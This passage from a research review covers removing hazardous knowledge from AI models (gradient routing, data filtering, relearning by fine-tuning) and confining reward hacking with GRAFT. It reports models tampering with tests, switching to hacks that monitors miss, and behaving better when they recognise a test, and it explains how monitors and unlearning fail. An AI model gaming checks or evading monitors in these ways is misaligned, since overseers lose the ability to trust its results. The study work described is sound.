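Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by turning off all the masking in a trained model and measuring each language's gradients relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text mainly updated the reserved parts, as expected if absorption occurs. But Spanish and English text produced updates of similar size in the general weights, which seems hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suggest that an update's direction matters as well as its size, and leave the question to later work.

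### Biology in a Wikipedia model

Errors in real labels are harder to handle than labels hidden at random. For example, an article about a drug may explain a good deal of biology but be labeled "medicine". Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with real labels by training a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology articles, 3.7% of the text, as the forget set. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons.

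The researchers compared SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM offered a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. Among checkpoints with the same loss on other subjects, the SGTM model was always worse at biology than the filtered models. Its final loss on subjects close to biology fell between those of the two filtered models, so it had kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that strict filtering removed, yet it was worse at biology than both.

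SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6% according to the paper's introduction, or 5% according to its results. Filtering caused no such slowdown. The filtered models finished slightly better at general subjects than a model trained on everything, because they used the same compute on less material.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology text and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the model trained on everything.

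| Model | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed seven times as much biology text as the RMU model. That amount is equivalent to two-thirds of Wikipedia's biology articles, which total about 137 million tokens. This result is much stronger evidence than the two-text test, and it suggests that very little biology remained in the general weights.

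SGTM's small lead over weak filtering is weaker evidence of an advantage because SGTM's general ability was also lower. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint of the weakly filtered model, chosen to match SGTM's loss on general text. The two models recovered at the same rate in the later stages of fine-tuning.

The experiment also doesn't closely resemble a real hazard. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, because models this small score too poorly on tests such as WMDP for the results to mean anything. Dangerous material would probably make up much less than 4% of a real training set, which would give the reserved parts less to learn from.

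### GRAM and separate modules for each subject

SGTM has a single on-off switch. Roland and colleagues wanted one for each dangerous subject, so that a biosecurity laboratory could use virology without also getting cybersecurity. GRAM adds a small module for each subject to the MLP block in every layer. The layer's output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the general MLP block, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Four modules give 2⁴, or 16, possible models.

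GRAM separates dangerous text from the general weights less strictly than SGTM does. In the main experiment, a randomly chosen half of the dangerous batches updated the general weights. Raising this share makes the model better at the dangerous subject when the module is on, but leaves more dangerous knowledge in the model when the module is off.

Roland and colleagues report most results as a compute ratio, because a loss of 2.8 can be good on one subject and poor on another. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data and keep a record of its loss on each subject as training proceeds. For any other model,

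compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach that model's loss ÷ baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

For example, suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and its loss on virology text reaches 2.8 at step 4,000 and 2.5 at the end. A model with a virology loss of 2.8 then has a compute ratio of 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.4, meaning it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did 40% of the way through training. The goal is a ratio near 1 for subjects the model should keep and a low ratio for subjects it should lose.

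The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. It compared GRAM with five filtered models. One was trained on only the 44 general topics, and each of the others was trained on those plus one of the four topics with modules. GRAM's average ratio was 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep and 0.94 on the general topics, while filtering averaged 0.96 on both. In the configuration that kept stories about aliens, the ratio for stories about deadlines was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

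The compute ratio is informative only when compared with the ratio for a filtered model. Even the filtered model, which had never read a labelled deadline story, reached 0.65, so a ratio of 0.61 does not indicate poor removal. Most of what a model needs to predict a children's story is ordinary English, which it can learn from text on any topic.

### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models and more realistic data. The general data was 16 billion tokens of web text, scientific papers and code. The four removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with about 40 million tokens each. Lisp stood in for a specialised or private body of code. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three main alternatives:

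- Filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains one model on general data only, then freezes it and trains a small adapter for each subject.
- MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on dangerous text.

To test for relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the removed subject. GRAM and LoRA matched filtering in how much other knowledge they kept, how much of the subject they removed, and how little of it returned after fine-tuning. GRAM and LoRA needed the compute of one training run to cover five configurations, while filtering needed five runs. MaxEnt looked effective until the relearning test, which reversed most of its effect.

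The attack used only half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues describe it as a model of a limited adversary and expect that more text or compute would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models. The Wikipedia model, less than a third of the size, took 92 million tokens to recover fully.

LoRA's strong results matter to a developer choosing between the methods because its removal is easier to trust. The general weights are never trained on text labeled dangerous, so detaching the adapters leaves exactly the filtered model. With GRAM, developers have to test whether the general weights stayed free of dangerous knowledge. However, the experiment may have overstated LoRA's performance, because each subject had little data and the models trained on it in a single pass. Small adapters may not be able to hold everything a model could learn from a larger collection.

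GRAM did better than LoRA when users needed several subjects at once. With all four GRAM modules on, the model did as well on virology as it had with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. Adding all four LoRA adapters together made the model worse at everything.

The methods differed more when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering and LoRA treated this half as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module on. The average ratio on subjects the models were meant to lose was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for each of the other two. Absorption would explain this, but the researchers did not test that directly. They also removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss whole kinds of dangerous text, such as material in another language or in an unusual format.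 The labelled examples may then teach a module too little to help it absorb the rest.

Missing labels are a serious problem. According to Shilov and colleagues, one published classifier for hazardous biology catches 98% of it, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data. A less aggressive filter would let more dangerous text through. With GRAM or SGTM, uncertain documents can stay in the training set without a label.

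Other researchers developed a similar method, NULLs, at about the same time as GRAM. Another approach, Redirection for Erasing Memory, adds neurons to a model after training and moves the unwanted knowledge into them.

### Results in larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, both before and after the relearning test.

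The fall after relearning is partly due to the design of the test, which used half a million tokens of fine-tuning text for every model. If all the models were trained on about 20 tokens of general text per parameter, as the 800-million-parameter model was, the training data would have included about 2.5 million tokens on each dangerous subject for the smallest model and about 250 million for the largest. The attacker would then have a fifth of the removed text for the smallest model and a five-hundredth of it for the largest.

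A lower ratio also doesn't mean that a larger model knows less about the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better at them in absolute terms. Suppose that, with nothing removed, a small model ends training with a virology loss of 3.0 and a large one with 2.4. If the large model has a loss of 2.7 without its virology module, its compute ratio might be only 0.3, yet it still predicts virology text better than the intact small model. Larger models learn more general biology and chemistry, and they make better use of it. A developer who cares about a fixed level of danger, such as whether a model can help someone culture a virus, would need to test for that directly.

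The trend also rests on few runs, because the researchers trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM's virology score with the module on did not fit the trend, which they attribute to poorly chosen settings.

### From experiments to working assistants

These models only predict text. Nobody has yet shown how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions as an assistant does, and that training could weaken the separation between the modules and the general weights. If the virology module is on when the model trains on a question about viruses, the general weights may learn part of the answer. If the module is off, the model may not learn how to use it in conversation. The results also all measure prediction, which may not match how much practical help a model could give.

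Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. One obstacle is that GRAM complicates the most expensive step in building a model. Another is that some dangerous skills may overlap so much with useful ones that no method could separate them. For instance, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as writing the program well.

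Deleting a module also doesn't stop a model from using information a user supplies. Someone could paste a virology paper into the prompt and ask the model to explain or apply it. Researchers have shown that this works on filtered models, and Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM models to be just as vulnerable. They present SGTM as one layer of defence among several. A company would still need to screen what users send and what the model returns.

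### Whether filtered models withstand fine-tuning

All of these studies treat a filtered model as the standard that removal should meet. Research on language models supports this standard. In Chen, Tucker and colleagues' *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), filtering out text about weapons of mass destruction reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing, and left useful abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered language models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject.

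Models trained on biological sequences have proved less resistant. Evo 2 is a published DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes fine-tuning it on related viruses. The model's ability with those viruses spread to the excluded ones within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

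In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and several partners published a more systematic test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others without various groups of viral proteins, so they could measure how much ability each filter removed.

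By the usual measures, filtering worked well. It made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions for others, and the effect was larger in larger models. On a test of how mutations affect viral proteins, scaling from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved a filtered model only 36% as much as an unfiltered one. Most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models predicted best.

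Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. Even the 3-billion-parameter model matched its unfiltered counterpart after 14 to 24 exaFLOPs of computation (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), which would cost between $47 and $79. By a standard estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, that is less than half a percent of the computation used in the original training. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls filtering effective and selective "but not necessarily durable".

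The results for language models look less reassuring by the same arithmetic. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the long fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. At their prices, training on the 92 million biology tokens that restored the SGTM model's knowledge, plus an equal amount of other text, would cost roughly one dollar. SGTM's sevenfold advantage over RMU shows that it removed more knowledge, but the cost wouldn't deter anyone from restoring that knowledge in a model of that size.

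Comparing an edited model with one trained on filtered data can still show how much knowledge the edit left behind, but it can't show that an attacker will fail, because anyone with the weights, the right data and a modest budget can teach the model the subject again. A removal method can resist this retraining better than filtering only if it also makes the model harder to teach.

The compute needed for recovery by fine-tuning could still become an obstacle for much larger models. In the protein models, the group of proteins that was slowest to recover required 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. The larger models also needed a larger fraction of their original training data, whereas the earlier study of token-level filtering found the opposite trend in language models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each protein model only once and for fewer steps than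 the original ESM-2 models, whose design they copied. Longer training would probably have widened the gap that fine-tuning had to close.

An attacker also has to obtain the data. This is easy for proteins because most sequences are public, but it may be much harder for other dangerous subjects. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to either the models or the data. Removing one family of viruses had little effect on predictions for the others, which suggests that the models need data on a particular family to predict that family well.

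Even if the dangerous data were withheld, fine-tuning on permitted data could restore much of the missing ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, though it had not been trained on any viral proteins. The gain closed 63% of the gap that separated it from the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same measurements also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind.

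## Confining reward hacking to a removable adapter

Gradient routing can also separate an unwanted behavior from a skill that a model learns at the same time. This matters in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Models trained this way often learn reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. For example, a coding model may change the tests that check its program instead of fixing the program.

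*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which trains reward hacking into an adapter that developers then delete. To decide what goes into the adapter, GRAFT uses a monitor, a program or second model that checks each attempt for hacking. Real monitors miss some hacks, so the method has to work even when some hacks are unlabeled.

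### Penalties that teach undetected hacking

The obvious way to use a monitor is to subtract points from every attempt it flags. Ward and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small model that answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" A correct answer earns 1 point, and a flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each of the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" and "indeed". The monitor catches every one of these words except "indeed". Suppose developers subtract 2 points from flagged answers:

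| Answer | Reward | Flagged | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow. | 1.1 | Yes | −0.9 |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

Without a penalty, the model learned to use both "actually" and "indeed", but with one it consistently used "indeed". The monitor no longer flagged anything, so a developer would think the penalty had worked.

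In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found the same problem with more realistic monitors. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by tampering with the tests, and repeated each experiment ten times. The monitor was either another language model or a probe that read Qwen's activations. Most runs still ended in hacking, because Qwen learned forms of hacking that the monitor missed.

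The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. At 70% and 90% accuracy, these worked at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Unlike a consistent blind spot, random mistakes don't make one kind of hack less likely to be caught than the others. Dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them gave no benefit when the monitor was a language model, and with probes some runs still learned hacks that the probe couldn't detect from the start.

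Penalties can limit reward hacking if the monitor catches every hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of arithmetic puzzles in which every hack involves tampering with a file, so a simple comparison of the files detects them all. Penalties based on this comparison kept hacking below 20%, and the model continued to improve at the puzzles.

### How GRAFT divides the learning

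GRAFT leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from each attempt. Developers freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons to every MLP block. They will keep one set, the retain adapter, and delete the other, the forget adapter. Each training step has three parts:

1. With both adapters on, the model attempts the training tasks and receives the usual reward.
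2. The monitor checks the attempts. Those it doesn't flag update both adapters. Those it flags update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual gradient.
3. With the forget adapter off, the model attempts separate tasks that offer no way to hack, called the anchor environment. These attempts update only the retain adapter.

The monitor never changes the reward, so "actually yellow" and "indeed yellow" both still earn 1.1 points, and the model gains nothing by switching to the hack that the monitor misses. The doubled gradient also helps avoid favouring the missed hack. A flagged attempt changes one adapter instead of two, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly, which would in effect penalise them.

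Ward and colleagues also had to change how the training algorithm compares attempts. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and training strengthens those that earn more than the group's average reward. Suppose four attempts earn 1.1, 1.1, 1 and 0, and the monitor flags the two that earn 1.1. The average is 0.8, so the unflagged attempts are 0.2 above it and 0.8 below it. The retain adapter learns only from these two, so it would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT therefore averages only the unflagged rewards. The average becomes 0.5, with one attempt 0.5 above it and the other 0.5 below.

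The anchor tasks are there because nothing else trains the model in the form that developers will deploy, with the forget adapter gone.

The design of the adapters matters too. When Ward and colleagues tried LoRA adapters, the hacking separated less cleanly. They think this is because two LoRA adapters add to the same weight matrix, so unflagged attempts tend to change both adapters in similar ways.

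### Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles

The main experiment used the puzzles from Countdown-Code. The model receives numbers, such as 44, 19 and 35, and must combine them to reach a target, such as 98. It gets one file for its answer and another containing a test, and it returns both. It earns the reward if its answer passes the test it returned. The model can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that it must use each number exactly once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor flagged every replaced test and no other kind of hack.

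Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked examples, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, so that it would discover hacking reliably. The resulting base model hacked on 4.7% of attempts. They then ran GRAFT with eight random seeds and each alternative method with three. GRAFT's anchor tasks were LeetCode programming problems. They measured real skill on a version of the puzzles in which hacking was impossible.

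With no intervention, the model replaced the test on most attempts, and two of the three runs collapsed. With penalties, the model stopped replacing tests but removed the rule about the numbers on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to 1.6%. The gain in skill over the base model is roughly 16 percentage points according to the paper's text, but the appendix lists solve rates of 79.2% and 60.2%, a gain of 19 points.

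Three variations show which parts of the method were responsible:

| Variation | Difference from GRAFT | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No routing | All attempts update both adapters, and developers still delete one | Similar skill, about 22% hacking |
| Anchor tasks only | No training on the puzzles | No increase in hacking, slight gain in skill |
| No anchor tasks | The forget adapter stays on throughout training | 77.8% solved, 0.4% hacking |

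Deleting half of the new neurons therefore removed the hacking only when training had first sent flagged attempts to that half. Most of the gain in skill came from practising the puzzles, since the LeetCode problems alone added little.

A developer could not have made these comparisons, because they depend on knowing about every hack. Ward and colleagues worked out which model a developer would choose with only the reward and the monitor to go on. Among the alternatives to GRAFT, the developer would choose a penalised model that hacked on 28% of attempts. Ward and colleagues deliberately picked tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so the experiment doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice.

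The experiment also lacks a comparison with early stopping, where developers stop training when hacking starts to rise. *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight*, a critique of an earlier test of gradient routing in reinforcement learning, found that a simple method with early stopping did about as well as routing.

Deleting the adapter removes a tendency to hack, but not necessarily the knowledge of how to do it. The base model already hacked occasionally, and its weights stayed the same. Ward and colleagues report no relearning test, so it is unclear how quickly further training would bring the tendency back.

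### Inoculation prompting as an alternative

Inoculation prompting is a simpler way to stop a model from learning an unwanted behaviour. Developers add an instruction asking for the behaviour to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. The idea is that the model learns to misbehave when asked, rather than in general.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that were all reward hacks. The training instructions asked for code that would pass the given test but fail on other inputs. With two of the four instructions, the model did better after training than before, probably because it learned to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the hacks.

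The instructions that most strongly produced the unwanted behaviour before training usually worked best, which gives developers a way to choose them. But small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on sycophancy, replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" made one instruction much less effective.

In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes which responses the model generates during training. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking in the finished model, but early in training the model became much worse at solving the puzzles, and it only partly recovered.

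*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting*, a forum post, reports that models trained with inoculation prompting can still show the unwanted trait after the training instruction is removed, when a prompt resembles that instruction or concerns the same subject.

In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, inoculation prompting reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, and left the model less skilled than GRAFT did. Preventative steering, which adds an unwanted direction to the activations during training, had the same shortcomings. The comparison may be unfair to inoculation prompting because the researchers did not tune its learning rate separately. They used the same rate as in the runs with no intervention, which was three times GRAFT's, and most of those runs collapsed.

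Inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both hacking and skill when only half of the puzzles allowed hacking. A model that hacks at every opportunity still practices solving the other half honestly. GRAFT's advantage may therefore be largest when every task can be hacked.

### Hacks that the monitor never flags

The Qwen3-8B experiment provides little evidence about whether GRAFT can remove hacks that the monitor misses, because the model used almost no such hacks. Replacing the test already earned the full reward, so training did little to encourage other hacks. Six toy environments provide better evidence, because in some of them the model used undetected hacks throughout training.

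Ward and colleagues trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on tasks like the banana question. In other environments, the model could earn extra reward by repeating a phrase, flattering the user, or copying a list instead of sorting it. Half of the prompts gave no reward for hacking.

The researchers struggled to design suitable anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they reused the training tasks with the forget adapter off and a 2-point penalty for flagged answers. The monitor's verdict was therefore part of the reward in these experiments, for 128 of the 640 answers in each batch.

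Models trained with ordinary penalties or only on unflagged answers used undetected hacks almost exclusively. After developers deleted the forget adapter, the GRAFT models hacked less than those trained with any other method and did better on the tasks than the base model. The penalties on anchor answers probably don't explain this, since penalties alone taught the model hacks that the monitor missed. Without routing, both kinds of hack remained.

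Deleting the adapter also removes hacks that the monitor never flagged, for two possible reasons. One is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes up most of what the model learns from unflagged hacks because it already contains related features. The other resembles inoculation prompting. If the forget adapter already makes an unflagged hack likely, training changes the retain adapter less. Ward and colleagues found only limited evidence for either. In exploratory tests, they did not see the clear difference in gradients between the adapters that absorption should produce.

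Both explanations require flagged and unflagged hacks to have something in common. In the addition environment, the monitor originally caught answers containing "indeed" and missed those that used only the other three words. When the researchers swapped what it caught and missed, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time. Similar swaps in two other environments did not cause this failure.

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to how many hacks the monitor can still catch after the swap. In the addition environment, that was only about a fifth of the hacks the model produced before training. But the monitor for the banana questions also caught only about a fifth at the start, and GRAFT worked there. Which hacks a model comes to use most during training may matter more. The researchers had set up the original monitors so that, without intervention, models learned to rely heavily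 on hacks the monitor could detect. GRAFT probably works much less well when the monitor misses the hack the model uses most.

Random misses did less damage, and GRAFT often reduced hacking substantially even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the hacks it could normally detect. GRAFT models hacked less than the penalised models at every detection rate tested, though they often did worse on the intended task. Doing without a monitor is harder. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes an attempt to start two adapters in different states so that hacking would naturally collect in one of them. This suppressed about 63% of hacking, while methods that used labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

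GRAFT can also depend heavily on anchor training. In the toy experiments, performance on the intended task without it fell almost to zero in two environments and below the base model's in a third. Leaving it out made no significant difference to Qwen3-8B, but Ward and colleagues suspect that it would in a longer run. Developers may find it hard to get anchor tasks that are both free of loopholes and similar enough to the real ones. The researchers suggest using easier tasks, where developers can check the answers.

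GRAFT cannot help if the model stops attempting the intended task. In a harder version of the sorting environment, the model could not distinguish the prompts that rewarded copying, so it copied the list every time and never produced a sorted list for training to reinforce. Penalties did slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on some prompts.

### Qwen3-32B on longer programming tasks

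Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from fixed examples instead of its own attempts. They used Terminal Wrench, a collection of records of AI agents doing multi-step programming tasks. Half of the training examples contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of the hacking examples. The labelled examples updated only the forget adapter. Nearly all the unlabelled examples updated both adapters, although about 44% of them contained hacks. The researchers used a random 1% of the unlabelled examples for anchor training.

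The researchers tested the finished model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt telling it to look for ways to cheat the grading. With this prompt, the GRAFT model never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained on data with every hack removed each hacked on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model solved as many tasks correctly as the model trained on filtered data. Deletion alone again failed. When the researchers left out routing but still deleted one adapter, the model hacked on about 80% of tasks.

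Zero hacks in 99 tasks is compatible with a true rate of around 3%. The researchers also point out that ignoring an explicit instruction to find loopholes may be undesirable. A developer testing a grading system might want the model to find them.

Without the cheating prompt, the results were much less clear. Under most methods, including deletion without routing, the model hacked on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the model without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each method had only one training run. The labels were also missing at random, so this experiment did not test a monitor with a consistent blind spot.

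One of the alternatives was an inoculation adapter, which learns the unwanted behaviour first and then stays fixed while a second adapter learns the task. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this family of methods outperformed inoculation prompting and preventative steering across nine setups, although the size of the advantage is uncertain. GRAFT did better still on the programming tasks, which suggests that it helps to keep training the forget adapter alongside the retain adapter.

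These are the largest models on which anyone has reported using gradient routing, but the reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and gave them only one turn per task. Ward and colleagues have not tested GRAFT with language models as monitors, which a company would probably use.

### Useful skill in the deleted adapter

Unflagged attempts update both adapters, so the forget adapter can learn part of the intended skill as well as the hacking. Deleting it then removes that part of the skill too. This may be one reason GRAFT often did worse than penalties on the toy tasks.

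Another experiment gives some evidence on this, although Ward and colleagues designed it to test whether the forget adapter's hacking would appear in other tasks. They gave the puzzle-trained Qwen3-8B programming problems from LeetCode in a similar format. With both adapters on, the model hacked on 39.6% of attempts, versus 11.5% for the base model. It mostly did so by writing the expected answers directly into its programs, which was impossible in the puzzles, so the forget adapter had learned something about cheating that carried over to new tasks. Deleting that adapter lowered hacking to 9.9% and raised the share of hidden tests the model passed from 27.2% to 31.3%.

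The results were worse when the researchers changed the prompt format more. In four of five variations, the model hacked about as often as the base model even with both adapters on, so there was little extra hacking to remove. Deleting the forget adapter still lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

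## Evidence needed before an edited model is deployed

A developer who releases an edited model relies on the edit for inputs that nobody has tested. Google made a decision of this kind in 2015 with its Photos app, which sorted pictures by what they showed. Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised, disabled the label and promised longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

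WIRED looked at the app again in 2018. It reported, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*, that Google had stopped the app from returning "gorilla", even for pictures of gorillas, instead of fixing the fault. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) describes a test The New York Times ran that year with 44 images. The app found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. A Google spokesman said the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

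The block prevented a repeat of the insult, but it stopped Photos from correctly recognising a whole group of animals. It also kept people outside Google from checking whether the underlying problem had been fixed, because they cannot measure how often a classifier confuses two things if one of them never appears in its output. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that in 2020 a Google image-labelling service identified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". That was a different mistake, so it provides little evidence about Photos, but blocking one label could not have prevented it.

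Google's block guaranteed that the app would never return the blocked word, whatever the network computed. Ablating a component of a language model gives no such guarantee, because the model can express the same harmful content in many ways and the rest of the network may still produce it. Developers therefore have to rely on tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests can mislead if a model behaves better when it recognises one. Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of ordinary requests but never on a request that it recognises as a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 20% × 10% = 2%. Two very different edits would each halve that figure:

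| Edit | Tests recognised | Measured rate | Rate for real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2% | 10% |
| Halves the misbehaviour | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Makes tests easier to recognise | 90% | 1% | 10% |

A developer who picks components by how far their ablation lowers the test score could choose the second edit by accident.

Anthropic has looked for this problem by suppressing a model's internal representations. In its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the model's 2025 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), researchers found directions in the activations associated with being tested. They suppressed these directions while the model worked through test scenarios, and used unrelated directions as a control. In some scenarios the model then misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour in the ordinary tests had depended partly on recognising that it was being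 tested. Anthropic repeated the check in later system cards.

The misbehaviour rate measured under suppression is not an estimate of the rate among real users, because it could be too low or too high. It would be too low if the model also represents testing in ways that the researchers did not find. It could be too high because a direction that is active when a scenario looks staged may also be active when a request looks like a trick, and a model needs to detect tricks to refuse some harmful requests. Suppressing that direction could cause misbehaviour that no user would have seen. Steering with unrelated directions controls for general damage from steering, but not for this loss of useful caution.

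The check is still useful for an edited model if developers run it before and after the edit. In the example above, if the edits completely suppressed test recognition and had no other effect, the check would give 10% for the original model, 5% for the first edit and 10% for the second.

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI says that developers should track during training whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

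### What a clean run of tests can rule out

A model that treats tests like any other request may still fail too rarely for the tests to catch. Suppose each request has the same probability p of producing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

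If an edited model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be zero, but the trials can't show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

Developers can get a tighter bound on failures if they know which requests give the model an opportunity to misbehave. If only one request in 1,000 does, and all 300 trials used such requests, the bound falls to 1% of the 1,000 such requests received each day, or 10 failures a day.

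A single failure in the 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If developers then adjust the edit until the failed prompt passes, they need to test it on new prompts to bring the bound back to 1%, because they have now fitted the edit to the original 300.

The trials also have to be independent. Test sets often contain many rewordings of a few scenarios, and a model that handles one version of a scenario will probably handle the rest. If 300 prompts come from ten scenarios and the versions of each always succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials. The upper bound is then 26% and applies to the share of scenarios that fail.

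The formula doesn't apply when someone is trying to make the model fail. Random trials measure how common failures are, but an attacker needs only one working prompt, which they can then reuse or share. If one prompt in a million gets past an edit, 300 random trials have a 0.03% chance of including such a prompt. An automated search can be far more likely to find one, so the number of clean random trials is almost useless for predicting how long the edit would withstand that search. Developers need people and programs that search for failures, and should report how much effort the search took.

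Ordinary users can also break the assumption by using a model differently from the testers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and gave to a limited number of its own staff. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. The post recommends that tests match real use in the mix and length of tasks.

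Test length matters because the risk of an unwanted action builds up over a task. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, the chance of at least one is about 1% in a ten-step test and 63% in a 1,000-step task.

### Testing the version that users receive

Developers often test one version of a model and serve another. To save memory, they may store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. A common scheme rounds each weight w in a group to

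Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) ÷ 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the steps between permitted values are 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.330 to 0.332. At 4 bits, both round to 0.3 and the edit to that weight disappears.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested how quantisation affects unlearned models. They made models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels using six methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of two ways of protecting performance on a retain set. With that protection, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After 4-bit quantisation, without any retraining or further exposure to the forgotten text, they had 83%. In one case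 on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

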